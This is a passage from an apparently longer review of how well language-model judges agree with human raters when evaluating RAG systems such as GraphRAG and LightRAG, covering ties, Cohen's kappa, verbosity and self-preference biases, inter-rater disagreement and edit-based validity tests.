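| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The often-quoted figure of over 80% agreement excludes ties. Excluding them cut the number of votes comparing GPT-4 with people from 1,343 to 859, removing pairs on which GPT-4, the human rater or both had no clear preference. LightRAG's judge has to pick a winner in such cases, so the 85% agreement figure is little help in assessing many of its verdicts.

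Agreement also rose with the difference between the chatbots, from about 70% for the most closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the least. Many of the comparisons were easy because the six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. Competing RAG systems often use the same model to write their answers, so 70% is the more relevant figure for them. The raters also gave only a general preference, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge combines qualities such as accuracy, relevance and creativity.

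The same study named position bias, verbosity bias (length bias) and self-enhancement bias (self-preference). To test verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the new version before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two. Because the facts stayed the same, the test isolates length better than comparing two separately written answers.

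The evidence for self-enhancement was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the bias was real. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

### Raw agreement and kappa

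As with panels of judges, raw agreement between a judge and a person can be high simply because one system nearly always wins. Suppose that a judge and a person each compare 100 pairs of answers from systems A and B:

| | Evenly matched systems | A usually wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 42 | 82 |
| Both choose B | 42 | 2 |
| Only the judge chooses A | 8 | 8 |
| Only the person chooses A | 8 | 8 |
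| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

As with Krippendorff's alpha, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the right-hand column, each rater chooses A on 90 of 100 pairs. If their choices were independent, they would both choose A on 81% of pairs and both choose B on 1%, so $p_e$ is 82%. The observed agreement is 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11.

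The two raters in that column agree that A is generally better, but hardly agree on which questions B answers better. This agreement may be enough to rank the systems, but it gives little reason to trust the judge on any particular question.

Published comparisons can be just as one-sided. TagRAG won 94.1% of the diversity comparisons against vector RAG in Tao and colleagues' results. If a person also preferred TagRAG 94.1% of the time, that person and the judge would agree on about 89% of the pairs by chance.

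*Lost in Delegation* (2026) reports an evaluation in which a model labelled pairs of web searches as the same or different. The model matched the majority of three human annotators on 97% of 102 pairs, but kappa was only 0.65, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement.

Kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree. For *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), three analysts rated the same 100 items. At least two gave the same score on 99% of items, and all three did on 63%, yet the average kappa was 0.24. Most items received the top score, which left little variation in the scores, and one analyst was consistently stricter. It is therefore best to publish the full table of counts so that readers can calculate percentage agreement or kappa themselves.

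A similar correction for chance lowers the MT-Bench agreement between GPT-4 and people to 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with ties. Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected from random judges, which is 50% without ties and 33% with ties.

### When people disagree with each other

No judge can agree with everyone if people disagree among themselves. Suppose that on every question 70% of readers prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other. Two readers chosen at random will agree with probability

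$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58.$$

A judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with a random reader 70% of the time, which is the highest rate any judge could reach. Two readers agree with each other less often than that.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports results very close to these. Its 50 participants, who all had graduate-level training or verified expertise in a relevant field, judged ten pairs of research reports, with five participants per pair. Two participants judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time, while the model agreed with an individual participant 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the 68% figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 54% to 80%).

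This also explains how GPT-4 could agree with people more often (85%) than they agreed with each other (81%) on MT-Bench. If two people agree 81% of the time, a judge that always sides with the majority could agree with individuals up to 89% of the time, depending on how disagreements are spread across questions, so GPT-4's higher figure does not mean it judged better than people did.

Comparing a model with the majority vote of human raters can exaggerate its advantage over individual raters. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed with each other 56% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive, while the model matched their majority 72% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a majority vote removes some of the differences between individuals. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), where three people labeled each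 text, replacing the individual labels with the majority label raised agreement with the models by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha.

A fairer method is to leave out one rater at a time and test whether that rater or the model agrees more often with the remaining raters. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the model did at least as well as the left-out rater in 84.1% of these tests.

Human raters, like judge models, will probably agree with each other more on comprehensiveness than on empowerment, since an explanation that helps a newcomer may contain nothing new for a specialist. Low agreement between human raters and the judge would be hard to attribute to the judge without knowing how often the raters agree with each other on each criterion.

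### Long answers with a reference

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 automatic methods on a task much closer to judging comprehensiveness. The benchmark has 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers in English and Chinese, on 15 topics including law, medicine and engineering. Experts checked that each question's reference answer covered the key points.

The researchers deliberately chose pairs of answers that were hard to rank, such as exam answers with similar marks, forum posts with similar numbers of votes, and replies from two models of comparable ability. Annotators found the key information in the reference, checked which answer contained more of it, and chose a winner or a tie. Two annotators judged each pair independently, and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.65.

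The table shows how often some of the methods matched the annotators' verdicts. Fan and colleagues hired three more people with doctorates for the human baseline.

| Method | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 83.3% | 76.5% | 79.9% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 56.7% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE) | 55.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
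| Length | 42.8% | 52.6% | 47.7% |

The best model, o1-mini, averaged 19 points below the human baseline. GPT-4o scored only about 5 points higher than ROUGE. Current models would probably score higher, but many of the published win rates on the GraphRAG criteria come from models from the same period as these.

The models were particularly poor at recognizing ties. When the annotators called a tie, GPT-4o agreed in only 9.2% of the English cases and 14.6% of the Chinese ones, the best result among the seven models with published figures. The instructions allowed ties, but the models almost always picked a winner. Adding a tie option to LightRAG's prompt might therefore change fewer verdicts than expected.

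Each human comparison in LFQA-E took about 7 minutes. At that speed, two people could each judge 125 pairs in about 29 hours of combined work. Separate verdicts on each criterion would take longer, as would longer answers, and the raters would have no reference. Still, a research group could easily collect human ratings for a single pair of systems.

Raters have an easier task when they compare one answer with a reference, as in *Judge's Verdict* (2025). Three experts scored each of 1,994 answers from RAG systems, giving 1 if the answer fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed to or contradicted the facts. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.79.

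In the *Judge's Verdict* task, a reference answer specifies what a correct answer should contain, and some of the questions come from benchmarks with short, definite answers, such as SQuAD and HotpotQA. A judge using the GraphRAG criteria has to determine what a full answer would cover without a reference, then compare two long answers that may each include something the other lacks. A model could match the experts very closely on the *Judge's Verdict* task and still be poor at judging answers by the GraphRAG criteria.

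### Ratings of breadth and depth

For *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts rated the breadth, depth and overall quality of 72 research reports on a scale from 1 to 10. Six AI agents had written the reports, one per agent for each of 12 tasks. The benchmark's automatic metrics had rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.833 with the experts' average ratings.

This is the most encouraging evidence for comprehensiveness, because it shows that automatic evaluation can track how broad a report seems to experts. But the benchmark's model checks each report against a list of specific requirements, so somebody first has to decide what a good report should contain. A pairwise judge picks the more comprehensive of two answers without such a list.

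*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found lower agreement. A model's rankings of reports exactly matched people's rankings 61.11% of the time, even after the researchers had refined the model's scoring to bring it closer to expert judgments. An exact match is a strict test, since swapping two neighbouring reports counts as a failure.

Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared a model's assessments of research reports with those of near-experts, who knew the general field, and deep experts, whose expertise was closer to the question. The model's scores correlated better with the near-experts' scores, except on relevance, where agreement was 43.3% with near-experts and 54.7% with deep experts. A model judge may therefore represent a general researcher better than a specialist. The imagined users in the GraphRAG evaluation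 include technology journalists and health educators, so people who do those jobs would be the most informative raters.

Raters should also give their own verdicts before they see the judge's. For *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people reviewed a judge's scores and reasoning on 254 criteria and marked 97.5% as reasonable. But people can find a verdict reasonable without sharing it, so the 97.5% is not a rate of agreement. When raters on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases, but were willing to change their choice in only 34%.

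### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Researchers usually treat agreement with people as evidence that a judge is valid. Chehbouni and colleagues call this convergent validity, the agreement of a new measure with an established one. They point out that this evidence depends on the quality of the human ratings, and cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions of the criteria. Human raters can also let a general impression affect their scores on separate criteria, as the essay experiments showed.

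*A Judge Should Know What Changed* tests validity more directly. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit makes no relevant difference and change it when an edit does. For an original text $x$ and an edited text $T(x)$, the paper measures

$$S = P\bigl(J(x)=J(T(x))\bigr) \text{ for irrelevant edits}, \qquad R = P\bigl(J(x)\neq J(T(x))\bigr) \text{ for relevant edits},$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict. A judge that gave every text the same verdict would have a perfect $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0.

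The researchers applied this to scientific claims, and seven models judged whether each claim went beyond the evidence. Irrelevant edits changed things like formatting or clause order, while relevant edits made the claim broader or more certain. Three people labelled each pair of sentences without knowing which one was edited, and an edit counted only if the majority confirmed its intended effect.

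The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The most sensitive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the relevant edits, while Llama 4 Scout did so after 9.3%. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21.0% of the time, even though the human annotators agreed that these edits made the claim stronger.

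Overclaiming in a single sentence is very different from comprehensiveness in a long answer, so these percentages do not carry over, but the method does. Swapping the order of the answers or repeating a comparison tests only whether verdicts are stable. To test whether a judge responds to comprehensiveness, researchers could remove one important point from an answer, keep the length the same, and see whether the answer loses more often. For diversity, they could replace one of two opposing views with more detail about the other. In both cases, people would first need to confirm that the edit made the answer worse on that criterion.

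The same paper also tested how much of the agreement with existing labels is possible without understanding the answers. Its predictors saw only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. They had to guess which of two answers the label favoured:

| Set of comparisons | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
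| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

Random guessing would match the human choice 50% of the time. On MT-Bench, a program that used only surface features, not the meaning of the answers, did about 17 points better than chance. GPT-4 did 35 points better when ties are left out. The program therefore achieved roughly half of GPT-4's advantage, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same votes.

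One explanation is that people prefer long, neatly formatted answers. Another is that the better chatbots also wrote longer answers, and voters may have been judging the content rather than the length. The paper cannot separate these explanations. If the first is right, people and models may agree partly because both prefer long answers, and comparing a judge with human ratings would then make its length bias look like good judgment.

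More careful instructions may reduce the influence of length on human raters. In LFQA-E, where annotators checked each answer against the key points in a reference, a rule based on length matched their judgments 47.7% of the time. This is not directly comparable with the MT-Bench figure because LFQA-E includes ties, but it suggests that length had much less influence. Another remedy is to include each answer in three styles, as RM-Bench does, so that style is a poor guide to which answer is correct.

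### Human ratings of the questions

People have rated one part of the GraphRAG-style evaluation, the test questions. For *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng and colleagues recruited 40 people aged 20 to 28 from academic institutions to rate 30 questions about *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. A model had written half of the questions from summaries, the method that Zeng and colleagues attribute to GraphRAG and LightRAG. It had written the other half from a knowledge graph and the matching passages of the book. The participants rated each question from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

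| Quality | From summaries | From the graph and text |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.56 | 4.45 |
| Specific | 3.40 | 4.40 |
| Answerable from the book alone | 2.92 | 4.40 |

The largest gap was in answerability. The summaries consisted of text from the beginning and end of the source, and 53.3% of the questions written from them focused on minor characters from the opening, such as Mr Dursley. In the full sets of 150 questions, the summary-based questions mentioned 11 distinct entities from the book, while the others mentioned 64.

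Poor questions would also undermine a study of human agreement. If the book does not contain the answer, people would have to judge by general knowledge and writing style, as the model does. They could then agree closely with the model, but that agreement would not be evidence about retrieval.

The study used only one novel, which probably exaggerates the problem. The beginning and end of a novel leave out most of the plot, whereas a summary of a news collection would include the beginning and end of every article. The participants also relied on a short plot summary and their general knowledge of the story, so some of their ratings may reflect what they remembered.

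Answerability is also a debatable standard for global questions. A question scored high only if the text alone could answer it fully. One of GraphRAG's questions is whether any health articles contradict each other, and if so, why. The articles may show a contradiction without explaining it, so the question could score badly and still be a good test of a system for exploring a collection.
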